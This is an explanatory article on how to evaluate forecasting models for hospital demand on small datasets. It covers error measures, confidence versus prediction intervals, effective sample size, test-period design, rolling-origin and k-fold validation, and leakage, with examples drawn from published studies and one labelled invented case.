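# Evaluating forecasting models on small hospital datasets: confidence intervals, repeated runs and claims of relative improvement

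## How hospital forecasts are tested, and what counts as few data

Hospital demand forecasting estimates how many patients a hospital will receive, admit or have in its beds over the coming hours, weeks or months, usually from the hospital's own past counts. Managers use the forecasts to plan rosters, free up beds and schedule surgery. A typical paper compares several forecasting methods on one hospital's records and reports that one, often a machine-learning method, makes smaller errors than the rest. The reliability of that result depends on how the researchers measured the errors and how much time the measurements covered.

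### What hospitals forecast, and with which methods

Much of the research concerns emergency departments. *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting* (Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,202 consecutive days of counts, nearly nine years, to forecast daily visits to a department in Florida. *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms* (Antczak, Montgomery and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of daily arrivals (1,826 days) at an Australian hospital, also split by admitting ward. *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations* (Sas, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) covers 485 days at a county hospital in Romania.

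Other forecasts concern patients already in the hospital. *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy* (Fattouh, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) uses daily counts of the beds occupied at midnight in Freiburg from 2010 to 2023. *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* (Poursoltan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses about two years of records from two San Diego emergency departments to forecast "boarding" patients, who need admission but wait in the emergency department because no bed is free. Monthly counts provide far fewer values. *Time series forecasting of red blood cell demand in hematology patients* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has 120 values from ten years of red-blood-cell use, and *Using electronic medical records to analyze outpatient visits of persons with epilepsy* has 72 from six years of clinic visits.

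Most of these studies use the same few families of methods. SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average) is a statistical model that forecasts a series from its recent values and forecast errors, and from those one season earlier, such as on the same weekday last week. It first subtracts earlier values from later ones to remove trend and seasonality. A variant, SARIMAX, adds outside information such as holidays or temperature. Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values, giving less weight to older ones. Some versions also track a trend and a seasonal pattern.

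Gradient boosting is a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are two common programs that implement it. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a neural network that processes the days in order and keeps a running summary, with adjustable gates that control how much of the old summary is kept at each new day. The LSTM of Antczak and colleagues takes 14 days of data as input and forecasts the next seven.

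Pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, are the newest family. Their developers train them on large collections of series from elsewhere, and a hospital can then enter its own past counts and get a forecast without fitting anything. This is called zero-shot forecasting, and it appeals to hospitals with short records. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, three such models each had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural baseline listed. Results in San Diego were more mixed. Google's TimesFM beat a plain two-week average at every horizon at the Hillcrest site, but at La Jolla it was about level with that average one and two days ahead and worse at three and four.

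### How a test works

To test a forecasting method, a researcher picks a moment in the record, called the forecast origin, makes a forecast using only the data available by then, and compares it with what happened. The horizon is the time between the origin and the date being forecast. The test period is the stretch of data that the researcher keeps out of model building and uses only to measure error.

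*Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes fixed-origin evaluation, in which the origin stays put, from rolling-origin evaluation, in which it moves forward through the series. Each move provides another test period and a little more data for refitting the model. Huang and colleagues moved their origin forward a week at a time, 453 times, each time training their models on the preceding 365 days and forecasting the next seven.

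The error measure that most of these studies share is the mean absolute error, or MAE. With *y* for the actual count on a test day, *ŷ* for the forecast and *n* for the number of forecasts,

MAE = ( |y₁ − ŷ₁| + |y₂ − ŷ₂| + … + |yₙ − ŷₙ| ) / n

Suppose a model forecasts 150 patients on each of three days, and 142, 155 and 161 arrive. The errors are 8, 5 and 11 patients, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 8 patients a day. Over- and under-forecasts count equally.

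Papers report two kinds of range beside such figures and often confuse them. A confidence interval is a range for an unknown average, here usually a model's long-run average error. A prediction interval is a range for a single future value, such as tomorrow's arrivals. Huang and colleagues give SARIMA an MAE of 9.60 with a 95% confidence interval of 9.29 to 9.91, about 0.3 patients to either side. The same forecasts came within 20 patients of the true count on 90.3% of days, so a 90% prediction interval would have to extend about 20 patients to either side of the forecast. A ward manager who mistook the confidence interval for a prediction interval would be badly short of nurses on some days.

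The labels that papers give their intervals are not always reliable. Poursoltan and colleagues shade a band around their forecasts of boarding patients and label it an 80% confidence interval, but they judge it by how many of the daily counts fall inside, which makes it a prediction interval. Fattouh and colleagues report both a prediction interval for the number of occupied beds and a 95% confidence interval for each error measure.

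### Four reasons why a measured error is uncertain

An MAE from a test is an estimate, and repeating the study under slightly different conditions would give a different number. The MAE can change with the test period, the training data, the randomness of training and the researcher's choices.

Some weeks are much harder to forecast than others. Antczak and colleagues tested on the last 180 days of their record, where XGBoost had an MAE of 6.63 on total arrivals. The MAE was 2.71 in its best seven-day window and 14.28 in its worst, because arrivals surged while the forecasts stayed flat. A test period of a month or two could easily have included or missed that surge, making the model look poor or excellent. Error also varied between months for the simple two-week average at San Diego's Hillcrest site. Its root mean squared error, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was 51% lower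 in the best of four test months than in the worst. At La Jolla it was 22% lower.

The choice of training data matters because a hospital has only one history, and fitting to a different stretch of it would produce a different model. The effect can be large when the record is short. In *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, a statistical model trained on the original short record had an error at least 21% higher than that of repeating the last known value. The same kind of model trained on an artificially extended record had an error 11% to 22% below that baseline's. Nearly everyone has to make a similar choice about pandemic years. Antczak and colleagues replaced the lockdown counts with synthetic ones, while Huang and colleagues kept the real ones.

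Training itself involves randomness. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, and boosting programs often draw random subsets of the data. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, and a training run is one complete training of the model with one seed. Antczak and colleagues trained XGBoost and the LSTM ten times each with different seeds. The standard deviation of the MAE across runs was 0.03 for XGBoost and 0.21 for the LSTM (the paper's text gives 0.30). They fitted SARIMAX once because it involves no random choices. All ten runs used the same 180 days, so the spread of 0.03 gives no information about the gap between 2.71 and 14.28.

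Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the size of these sources of variation on five tasks outside forecasting, ranging from image recognition to predicting how protein fragments bind. They varied one source at a time and repeated the training 200 times for each. Redrawing the data moved the results most. Changing the random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and the search for good model settings produced about as much as the starting weights. Redrawing the data changed both the training and the test examples, but they traced most of its effect to the limited size of the test set. Consecutive days in a hospital are not independent, as separate images are, so the choice of test period probably matters at least as much in hospital forecasting.

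The effect of the researcher's choices is harder to see, because a paper usually reports only the choices that were made. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared nineteen methods on the monthly sales of an online marketplace for repair technicians, keeping the data, horizon, period and forecast origins fixed. The company's existing method, last year's figure for the same month adjusted for recent momentum, ranked second when scored on the market total but seventeenth when scored on each customer separately. A hospital has a similar choice between forecasting total arrivals and forecasting each ward. Antczak and colleagues found that XGBoost performed best for all arrivals and SARIMAX for the most complex cases.

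The choice of datasets can matter just as much. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that, by choosing which four datasets to use, a researcher could have presented 46% of the compared models as the best. A team can do much the same thing without dishonesty if it tries several test periods or several ways of handling pandemic data and writes up the version that worked.

### Few weeks, few winters, few patients

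A dataset with thousands of rows can still provide very little evidence. In *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*, Alenezi, Sameh and colleagues (2026) used 8,040 hourly counts from a department in Madinah, Saudi Arabia, but their main test covered only 336 of those hours. The test period was a single fortnight in November, so each day of the week appeared only twice, and arrivals averaged 17.1 an hour, compared with 13.2 over the whole record. Ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients) had a mean absolute error of 3.75, and two neural networks had errors of 3.80 and 3.85. Statistical tests found no significant differences among the three. The researchers sensibly added tests on three separate months.

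The hours of one day are not independent evidence because their errors have common causes. If a respiratory virus is spreading and the model has no information about it, the forecast will be too low at ten o'clock, at eleven, and probably for the rest of the week. The amount of evidence depends on how many separate weeks the test contains, since weeks are closer to independent. Statisticians account for this correlation with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

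Adding more series does not always help. The influenza forecasts cover every US state in every week of the season, close to 3,000 state-weeks, but they come from only two winters, and a virus that spreads late or causes severe illness in the elderly does so in many states at once. Islam and Mohammed had the same problem with their customer forecasts, where 66,068 errors came from only 25 calendar months. They averaged the errors within each month and tested again. All nineteen methods that had beaten the company's own still did so, but their margins were wide, and Islam and Mohammed caution that smaller margins might not hold up.

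Test periods in hospital papers are often short in this sense. Sas and colleagues tested on four successive windows, all within April 2026, and could not distinguish SARIMA from Prophet, a forecasting program from Meta that adds a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. Liu and colleagues had ten years of monthly figures but tested only on January to June 2024, so their model was not tested on July to September, when use of red cells is highest. Even the 14-year Freiburg record has a version of this problem. Fattouh and colleagues forecast up to 180 days ahead from origins one month apart, so the same date could enter the test as many as six times, which, as they note, correlates the results from neighbouring origins.

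A dataset can cover many days but few patients. The neurology ward in the Australian data admitted an average of 0.68 emergency patients a day, so a 180-day test period would contain only about 120 of them. In data on occupied beds, a patient who stays ten nights appears in ten midnight counts, and a few long stays can raise a small ward's occupancy for a month.

Hewamalage and colleagues list a very short history, along with trends and outliers, among the characteristics that make a series hard to forecast and evaluate. For a hospital, "short" is best judged by how many times the thing being forecast has happened. Three years of daily counts cover more than a thousand days and about 150 weeks, but only three winters.

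### An invented example

In an invented example, a hospital has three years of daily emergency arrivals, about 150 a day. Its analysts keep the last 12 weeks (84 days) as the test period. Once a week during that period, each model forecasts the next seven days. The analysts train a neural network ten times, each with a different seed, and compare it with SARIMA and with the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same weekday last week.

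| Model (invented data) | MAE over the 84 test days, patients a day |
|---|---|
| Neural network, mean of ten training runs | 10.8 (standard deviation across runs 0.3) |
| SARIMA | 11.1 |
| Seasonal naive | 13.5 |

The analysts summarize their work as "MAE 10.8 (95% CI 10.6 to 11.0), 20% better than the baseline, best on every metric". The arithmetic is correct, and many published abstracts make similar claims. The following sections test each part of the claim.

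## Deciding what the result should apply to

The invented hospital's analysts reported that their network was "20% better than the baseline" without saying when or where the improvement applied. They might mean that the network made smaller errors during the 84 test days, that it will make smaller errors next year, or that other hospitals should adopt it too. Each claim needs different evidence, so it helps to choose the claim before designing the test.

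### Four claims, from narrow to broad

The narrowest claim is that this trained model had a smaller error than the baseline in these weeks. The analysts can check this by comparing the two errors. If one trained network had an MAE of 10.8 over the 84 days and the seasonal naive forecast had 13.5, the network did better. This claim doesn't need a confidence interval, because there is no unknown quantity to estimate.

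A hospital manager is more interested in whether the same trained model will do better at the hospital next year. The test weeks serve as a sample of future weeks, so the analysts need many of them, from all the seasons in which the hospital will use the model. Training ten more copies of the network does not help, since the hospital will run only one of them.

Published papers mostly imply that a training method, not just one trained model, does better on data like these. A reader in another city cannot use the trained model but can copy the method. To support this claim, researchers have to repeat the training as well as the testing, with different seeds and on different stretches of data. The same applies to any hospital that retrains its model regularly. Poursoltan and colleagues refitted their models every morning, so their four-month test measured the methods together with the retraining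 schedule.

Even a long record contains few non-overlapping training periods. Huang and colleagues moved their forecast origin forward one week at a time, so each 365-day training period shared 358 days with the previous one. Their whole record contains fewer than ten separate years to train on.

The broadest claim is that the method will do better in other hospitals, and only a test in several hospitals can support it.

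| Claim | What researchers have to repeat | Published numbers that are irrelevant to it |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model did better in these weeks | Nothing | Confidence intervals, significance tests, the spread across seeds |
| This trained model will do better here next year | Weeks, spread over several seasons and preferably several years | The spread across seeds, the number of rows in the data |
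| This training method does better on data like these | Weeks, training runs and training samples | The score of the best run, the number of refits on overlapping data |
| It will do better in other hospitals | Hospitals, with weeks and training runs in each | Any interval or significance test from a single hospital, however narrow or decisive |

In the invented example, the analysts' interval of 10.6 to 11.0 comes from ten training runs, all scored on the same 84 days. It reflects only the randomness of training, so on its own it cannot support a claim about next year or other hospitals.

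### How much information 84 days contain

For a claim about future weeks, the analysts need to know how many independent observations their 84 days are worth. If the daily errors were independent, with variance σ², the average of *n* of them would have variance σ²/*n*. Errors on neighbouring days usually resemble each other, so bad days arrive in runs and the average varies more. Writing ρ₁ for the correlation between errors one day apart, ρ₂ for two days apart and so on, the variance over a long test is approximately

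variance of the average ≈ (σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

In the simplest case the correlation fades by the same factor each day: *r* between neighbouring days, *r*² between days two apart, *r*³ between days three apart. These terms add up to *r*/(1 − *r*), and the bracket becomes (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

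With a correlation of 0.4, 84 days are equivalent to 84 × 0.6/1.4 = 36 independent days. The standard error of the MAE (the standard deviation of the average over repeated tests) is therefore √(84/36), or about 1.5, times the value calculated by treating the days as independent.

The correlation is also an estimate. A value of 0.4 measured from 84 days has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, which would put the effective sample size anywhere from 56 down to 21. Treating 36 as exact would be a mistake, though a less serious one than using 84.

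The value of *r* has to come from the quantity the analysts are averaging. For an MAE, that is the series of daily absolute errors, and for a comparison of two models it is the loss differential, the difference between their errors on the same day. The correlation of the arrivals themselves is irrelevant. A Monday peak makes arrivals highly predictable from one week to the next, but that pattern doesn't appear in the errors of a model that forecasts it well.

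The formula also tends to overestimate the effective sample size for hospital data, because the correlation often does not fade smoothly. A model that forecasts Mondays badly will make similar errors seven days apart. If the errors in the example also had a correlation of 0.2 at a distance of seven days, the effective sample size would fall from 36 to about 31. Seven daily forecasts from one origin also lack the same later information, so their errors are further correlated within each week. With the block bootstrap, which resamples whole stretches of consecutive days, analysts do not need to describe these patterns exactly.

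### Twelve weeks in one winter

The 36 effective days are evidence about conditions like those of the test. If the invented hospital's 12 weeks run from December to February, they contain one influenza wave and one Christmas. The analysts calculate *r* from deviations around that winter's own average error, so neither *r* nor the effective sample size will reflect whether the whole winter was unusually easy or hard to forecast. Extending the test to the end of March would add days, but the test would still cover only one winter. The hospital has records of only three winters, and the analysts need some of those to train the model.

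Many published tests have the same gap. The San Diego test of Poursoltan and colleagues ran from July to October 2024, without a winter month. Even within those four months, the simple two-week average had its lowest error in September at one hospital and in October at the other, although both are in the same city. The Madinah record of Alenezi and colleagues covers January to November 2024, so no month appears twice. Sas and colleagues had data from January 2025 to April 2026 and sensibly fitted Prophet without a yearly pattern, since May to December appear only once in their record and a single occurrence is not enough to separate a yearly pattern from a one-off event. The resulting model can follow a winter rise once it has begun, but cannot predict it beforehand.

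A large number of visits does not make up for data that covers only a short period. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies published since 2020. One used 37,711 visits, all from August 2018, and another used 12,945 visits from a single month.

Seasons also differ between places. Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, forecast visits in Palma de Mallorca from tourism, weather, calendar and demographic data. They include tourism because it changes the city's population so much over the year. Twelve summer weeks there would test a model under conditions that most hospitals never have.

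If the analysts cannot test on more seasons, they can narrow the claim. "Smaller errors than SARIMA from December to February" is less impressive than "smaller errors than SARIMA", but a roster planner can still use it.

### Ten series from one hospital

Researchers sometimes try to make up for a short record by forecasting many series at once. dos Santos Neto, Firmino and Ferreira (2026), in *Forecasting Oncology Demand Trends with Boosting-Based Bayesian Conjugate Models*, used weekly demand for the ten most requested cancer services at one hospital in Ceará, Brazil, from January 2023 to December 2024. Each series has 97 to 100 weekly values, and average weekly demand ranges from 11 appointments for stomach cancer to 153 for prostate cancer. Their model estimates the weekly rate from all past counts, updates it every week, and adds a correction based on its own past errors. They compared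 it with five other methods, including ARIMA (SARIMA without the seasonal part), XGBoost and an LSTM.

The paper reports that the new model significantly beat the second-best one in seven of the ten series, but its results table lists six wins and four inconclusive comparisons. One of the six wins has a test statistic of −1.70, short of the usual threshold of −1.96. The test formula also treats the weeks as independent. If the loss differentials had a week-to-week correlation of 0.4, every statistic would shrink by the factor of 1.5 worked out above, and another win, at −2.07, would become insignificant at about −1.4. The remaining four, from −5.26 to −14.30, would still be significant.

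Those four may have another explanation. The new model used each week's true count before forecasting the next week, whereas the LSTM took its own earlier forecasts as input, so part of the gap may come from fresher information. The size of the gains also suggests this. The new model's median percentage error was about 75% lower than that of ARIMA, XGBoost or the LSTM, but its advantage over simply repeating last week's value varied from series to series. That simple forecast came last on the study's main measure, how often a method predicted the direction of change correctly, but this was almost inevitable because it always predicts no change.

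The paper does not give the length of the test period, but a fifth of each series would be about 20 weeks. The ten series cover the same weeks in the same building, so a broken scanner or a backlog of referrals could affect several of them at once. Wins in several series are therefore better evidence than a win in one, but they are not independent, and they all come from one hospital over less than two years.

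### Forecasts made for each patient

When a model forecasts something about a patient, such as length of stay or tumour growth, the independent unit is the patient. A patient who appears several times in the test data still counts as one unit.

Kong (2026), in *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration*, forecast the size of a lesion on a patient's fifth CT scan from up to four earlier scans. The data contained 205 lesion histories from 129 patients. Kong took care to assign each patient entirely to either model building or testing, which left 38 histories from 26 patients for the test. The test would contain at most 26 independent cases if each patient's lesions behaved identically, and 38 if they had nothing in common.

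Kong trained the neural networks with ten seeds each, which produced 380 errors per network. Treating those as 380 test cases would have made the standard error about three times too small (√10 ≈ 3.2), because the extra seeds added no patients. Kong reported the spread across seeds separately. For the confidence intervals, Kong drew 26 patients at random from the 26, allowing repeats, kept each patient's lesions together, and recalculated the error. The interval was the middle 95% of the results from 5,000 such draws.

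The simple methods had lower errors than the standard neural network in this test. Given all four earlier scans, extending a straight line through the past sizes had a root mean squared error of 0.419 (on a logarithmic scale of size), against 0.451 for the network. Given only the latest scan, assuming no change had an error of 0.453, against 0.473 for the network. With only 26 patients, these differences do not establish which method is better, but they give no reason to prefer the network. The subgroups were even smaller. One method's prediction intervals contained the true value for seven of the eight lesions outside the chest and abdomen, and the 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%.

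Kong's data also limit what the result applies to. Only 205 of 2,117 candidate lesion histories included five or more scans, so the findings concern lesions that doctors chose to scan repeatedly. Reliable scan dates were not available, so the forecast horizon is the next scan rather than a fixed number of weeks.

If each patient contributes *m* of the *n* cases and the errors on one patient's cases have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Zheng and Tseng (2026), in *A Two-Level Clinical Novelty Prioritization Framework for Disease Trajectories*, forecast when patients would develop one of four chronic or disabling conditions after a hospital stay. Their test had 15,676 cases from 4,631 patients, about 3.4 each. With a correlation of 0.3, those cases would be equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones, or slightly fewer because some patients contributed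 far more cases than others.

Zheng and Tseng also resampled whole patients 5,000 times, using the same draws for both models and all five seeds so that each comparison covered identical patients. In a prespecified subgroup, predictions from the model with extra information about disease sequences were on average 20.1 days closer to the true date, with an interval of 13.3 to 27.0. Their data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database from one Boston hospital, so resampling patients does not show how the result would vary between hospitals. Patients treated in the same week also share conditions such as crowded wards and short-staffed shifts, so a length-of-stay forecast needs testing over many weeks as well as many patients.

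### Other hospitals

A model's advantage over its baseline varies from hospital to hospital, and a test in one hospital contains no information about how much. Suppose researchers test in *H* hospitals, each with the same effective number of days, and average the advantage across them. Writing τ² for the variance of the true advantage between hospitals and σ² for the variance of the daily loss differential,

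variance of the average advantage = τ²/H + σ²/(H × effective days per hospital)

Testing for longer shrinks only the right-hand term. With one hospital, the left-hand term is the full τ², the variance between hospitals, which can't be estimated from a single hospital. The interval that Huang and colleagues calculated from more than eight years of forecasts therefore applies only to their own department in Florida. They acknowledge this and warn that errors may be higher at hospitals with other referral patterns.

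Testing a model in two hospitals is barely better than testing it in one if the claim is meant to apply to other hospitals. Suppose a new model's error is lower than the baseline's by 1 patient a day in one hospital and by 3 in the other. The average improvement is 2 with a standard error of 1, but with two values the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from about −11 to 15. With the same spread among five hospitals, the interval would be 2 ± 1.8, and among eleven it would be 2 ± 0.95. The calculation assumes that the hospitals resemble a random sample of all those the claim should apply to. They probably do not, because hospitals that publish forecasting studies have good electronic records and someone able to analyse them.

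Of the 32 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 24 used a single emergency department. Nine trained on earlier data and tested on later data, four tested in a different hospital or region, and one ran its model prospectively, on live data. None measured an improvement in how a real department worked.

Some studies cover more sites. *Forecasting emergency department crowding* (2009) tested an existing forecasting tool at five institutions other than the one that developed it. Porto and Fogliatto, in *Enhanced forecasting of emergency department patient arrivals*, compared six machine-learning methods on daily arrivals at eleven departments in three countries. Either XGBoost or NNAR, a neural network that forecasts from recent values, was best in nine of the eleven, with average percentage errors between 5.03% and 14.1%. If the eleven were a random sample, the share of hospitals where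 one of those two methods is best could lie between 48% and 98%. Even this range is optimistic, because the two methods were grouped only after the results were known. Alenezi and colleagues later cited the study as finding that gradient-boosted models performed best across the eleven departments, leaving out the neural network and the two exceptions.

"It works in other hospitals" can also mean either that a model trained elsewhere works when a hospital installs it, or that the same kind of model works when a hospital trains it on its own records. A test of one does not establish the other. Retraining is usually safer, because bed numbers, referral habits and local holidays differ between hospitals. The ranking of the methods differed between San Diego's two sites, even though one health system runs both and the methods were fitted to each site's own data.

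Testing in a later year shows whether an advantage lasts when patients, staff and admission rules change. Ideally, researchers would vary the year and the hospital separately. One study in the review trained on 730 days from June 2016 to May 2018 and tested on 365 days of 2019 at a second site. If the error had risen, the researchers could not have told whether the change of year or the change of site caused the increase.

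### Breaks in the record, and forecasts that staff act on

All of these calculations assume that the future resembles the tested past, an assumption that a pandemic breaks within a week. *A Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Forecasting Models* covers one urban teaching hospital from January 2019 to December 2020. Holt–Winters, which is exponential smoothing with a trend and a season, was best at short horizons, and an LSTM was best at longer ones. The two years of daily data include only one pandemic, so they provide a single case of how these methods perform when arrivals suddenly collapse.

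How researchers treat a disrupted period changes what their result applies to. Antczak and colleagues used synthetic counts for the lockdown, so their result applies only to ordinary conditions. Huang and colleagues kept the real counts, so their average over nearly nine years includes one pandemic, a mixture that no particular future year is likely to match. Reporting the error for the disrupted months separately is more informative than either approach, because readers can then decide which figure applies to them. The same is true for smaller disruptions, such as the closure of a neighbouring emergency department or the opening of a new ward.

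A forecast can also change what it predicts. In San Diego, staff who manage beds across the health system received an automatic email each morning with forecasts of the number of boarding patients. The forecasts came from a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several series together from their past values, and staff considered them when planning discharges, transfers and operations. Suppose the model forecasts 60 boarding patients, staff discharge people early and postpone surgery, and only 45 patients end up boarding. The forecast is scored as 15 too high, although it may have been exactly right about what would have happened without it. A method whose forecasts nobody saw might have predicted 47 and would look far more accurate.

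Poursoltan and colleagues raise this problem and argue that the effect was small, because most daily counts stayed inside the model's 80% band. That is weak evidence, since a model refitted every morning gradually adapts to the way staff respond to it. They also note that procedures for acting on the forecasts were not yet complete during the test, which is more convincing.

The cleanest remedy is to run a new model silently on live data for a while, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and score it before anyone acts on its output. Once staff rely on the forecasts, the hospital could withhold them in randomly chosen weeks and compare errors only in those weeks, although staff would then lose that help if the forecasts are useful. The problem is much smaller for arrivals than for occupied beds or boarding patients, because a hospital has far more control over when patients leave than when they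 arrive.

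## Splitting a short series into training and test periods

The analysts at the invented hospital have three years of daily counts to split between training and testing. Each day they reserve for testing is unavailable for the first training run, and a careless split can make a useless model look accurate. They should settle the whole design before anyone sees a test error.

### The procedure, step by step

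The forecast horizon comes first, because it depends on the hospital's decisions and not on the data. A hospital that fixes its nurse rosters every Sunday night for the week ahead needs forecasts one to seven days out, so a model that is excellent only for the next day is of little use. The time of day when the forecast is made also matters. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model whose inputs include totals for the whole current day. It can't be run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five get the forecast on the day it covers.

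Next, the analysts set aside a test period at the end of the record and choose the forecast origins within it. Weekly origins on Sunday nights match the roster cycle and give 12 origins in 84 days. The three-day-ahead forecast then always falls on a Wednesday, so a large error there could come from the horizon or from the weekday. This doesn't matter for rostering, but analysts who want to know how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens could space the origins eight days apart instead.

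At each origin, the training window can expand, keeping everything since the start of the record, or slide, dropping the oldest days as new ones arrive. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, where dropping old data could mean losing one of only three winters. However, old data can mislead. Hirano and Wright (2018) note in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability* that economic forecasters often restrict the window or give old observations less weight, in case the underlying relationships have changed. The same concern applies to a hospital that opened a new ward eighteen months ago. Huang and colleagues chose a sliding window of 365 days so that it always covered a full seasonal cycle, but this also meant that no model was trained on two full winters. The choice hardly matters for exponential smoothing, which gives old data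 little weight.

The analysts then decide whether to refit the model at every forecast origin or only feed it the latest counts. Researchers usually refit statistical models each time and retrain machine-learning models occasionally, because retraining on large datasets takes a lot of computation. On a thousand rows it takes little, even for the 120 training runs needed to test ten seeds at 12 origins. The test should follow the schedule the hospital will use, so a hospital that plans to retrain once a year should not quote errors from a test with weekly refits.

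Tuning means choosing the settings that training does not fit, such as the number of trees or the number of past days a model takes as input. The analysts should compare settings on a validation period set aside within the training data, before the test period begins. Huang and colleagues tuned once, on the earliest part of their record, and kept those settings for all 453 weekly windows. This kept test data out of the tuning and took little compute, but settings chosen on the oldest data were still in use at the end of 2025. Analysts can instead retune as the forecast origin moves, using only the data available at each origin.

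### How long the test period should be

Suppose the hospital's record ends in February, so it contains three full winters. The table shows the advantages and disadvantages of different test periods. The last column uses the square-root rule from the previous section and assumes that errors are equally variable and equally correlated all year.

| Test period | Training days before the first origin | Winters in those training days | Winters tested | Standard error of the MAE, relative to a 12-week test |
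|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1,011 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 26 weeks | 913 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 52 weeks | 731 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 104 weeks | 367 | 1 | 2 | 0.34 |

A 52-week test period looks like the best compromise here. Compared with a 12-week test, it halves the standard error and covers every season. It removes 280 more days from the first training window, but none of them are winter days. Testing on two years would leave only one winter for training, which is not enough to learn a yearly pattern.

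Rolling the origin forward further reduces the training data lost to a long test period. With an expanding window, analysts add each week to the training data once they have scored it, so the last refit would use 1,088 of the 1,095 days. Because the hospital would install a model trained on all 1,095 days, the test is likely to overestimate that model's error slightly, which is safer than underestimating it.

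### Overlapping test windows

If the analysts moved the origin forward daily instead of weekly, the same 84 days would give 78 origins and 546 forecast errors, but not six times as much evidence, because seven forecasts would cover most days. If a neighbouring emergency department closed one Tuesday, that single event would produce seven large errors.

Di Domenico, Wohlfender and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting tool of hospital demand during heat periods*, used windows of this kind to forecast emergency visits at Bern University Hospital. They compared a regression model with and without temperature. For each summer from 2014 to 2022, they made 21-day forecasts from 65 successive starting days, giving 585 windows. Neighbouring windows share 20 of their 21 days. The 65 windows of one summer span 85 days, enough for four non-overlapping windows, so the nine summers contain about 36 of these.

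Across all windows the two models had similar errors in the first week, and the model with temperature did slightly better in the second and third. Its clear advantage came in windows with an average temperature above 22 °C. Overlap matters most in these windows, because one heatwave fills many neighbouring windows and the researchers describe heatwaves as quite rare in their data. The advantage is plausible, but it probably depends on a handful of hot spells. Daily origins are still worth having because they make the result less dependent on the starting day, but it would be a mistake to treat the windows as independent when calculating a confidence interval.

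### Random k-fold splitting

In most of machine learning, researchers test models by k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every observation is then used for both training and testing, which is attractive when data are scarce.

Splitting daily arrivals at random turns forecasting into filling gaps. If the test set contains a Wednesday in January, the training data will include both the Tuesday and the Thursday about four times in five. A flexible model can use them to infer how high the influenza wave was that week, which nobody could have known on the previous Sunday. Random gaps also interrupt exponential smoothing and LSTM networks, which process the days in order. The handbook *Forecasting* (2020) presents rolling-origin evaluation as the solution to these problems.

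Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that k-fold splitting is valid for purely autoregressive models if the models' errors are uncorrelated. These models predict a value only from a fixed number of preceding values, and when nothing predictable remains in their errors, neighbouring days give them no further help. In the paper's simulations and a real example, k-fold splitting performed better than the usual test on the end of the series.

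Hospital models often don't meet these conditions. Many include holidays or weather, so they are not purely autoregressive. The result also requires a stationary series, one whose behaviour does not change over time. A pandemic or a growing catchment area makes the series non-stationary unless the analysts remove the change first. They can check the errors for remaining correlation with a Ljung–Box test, whose null hypothesis is that the correlations at several time lags are all zero. If correlation remains, the k-fold error will probably be too low.

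Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that cross-validation can be biased even in the narrow case. Suppose a model predicts each day's count from the day before, and the analysts hold out one Wednesday for testing. The unpredictable part of Wednesday's count carries over into Thursday's, which is still in the training data, so the fitted model depends slightly on the part of Wednesday's count that it should have no information about. The bias can differ between models, so it can change which one wins. It disappears as the series grows, so it would be largest in short hospital series, though Lusompa gives no estimate of its size. Lusompa suggests leaving out whole blocks of time instead.

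Hewamalage and colleagues still recommend k-fold splitting for short series, once the analysts have dealt with trends and correlated errors, because the first fits in a rolling-origin test may have very little data. Bergmeir is also an author of that paper, so it is not an independent endorsement. The argument has some force for 60 monthly values, but much less for the invented hospital, whose first fit could use two years of daily counts. Where the conditions for k-fold splitting hold, a reasonable compromise is to use it to choose settings inside the training period and to take the published error from a rolling-origin test.

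### Leakage

Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that would not be available at the time of a real forecast. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed the literature and found documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalysed studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

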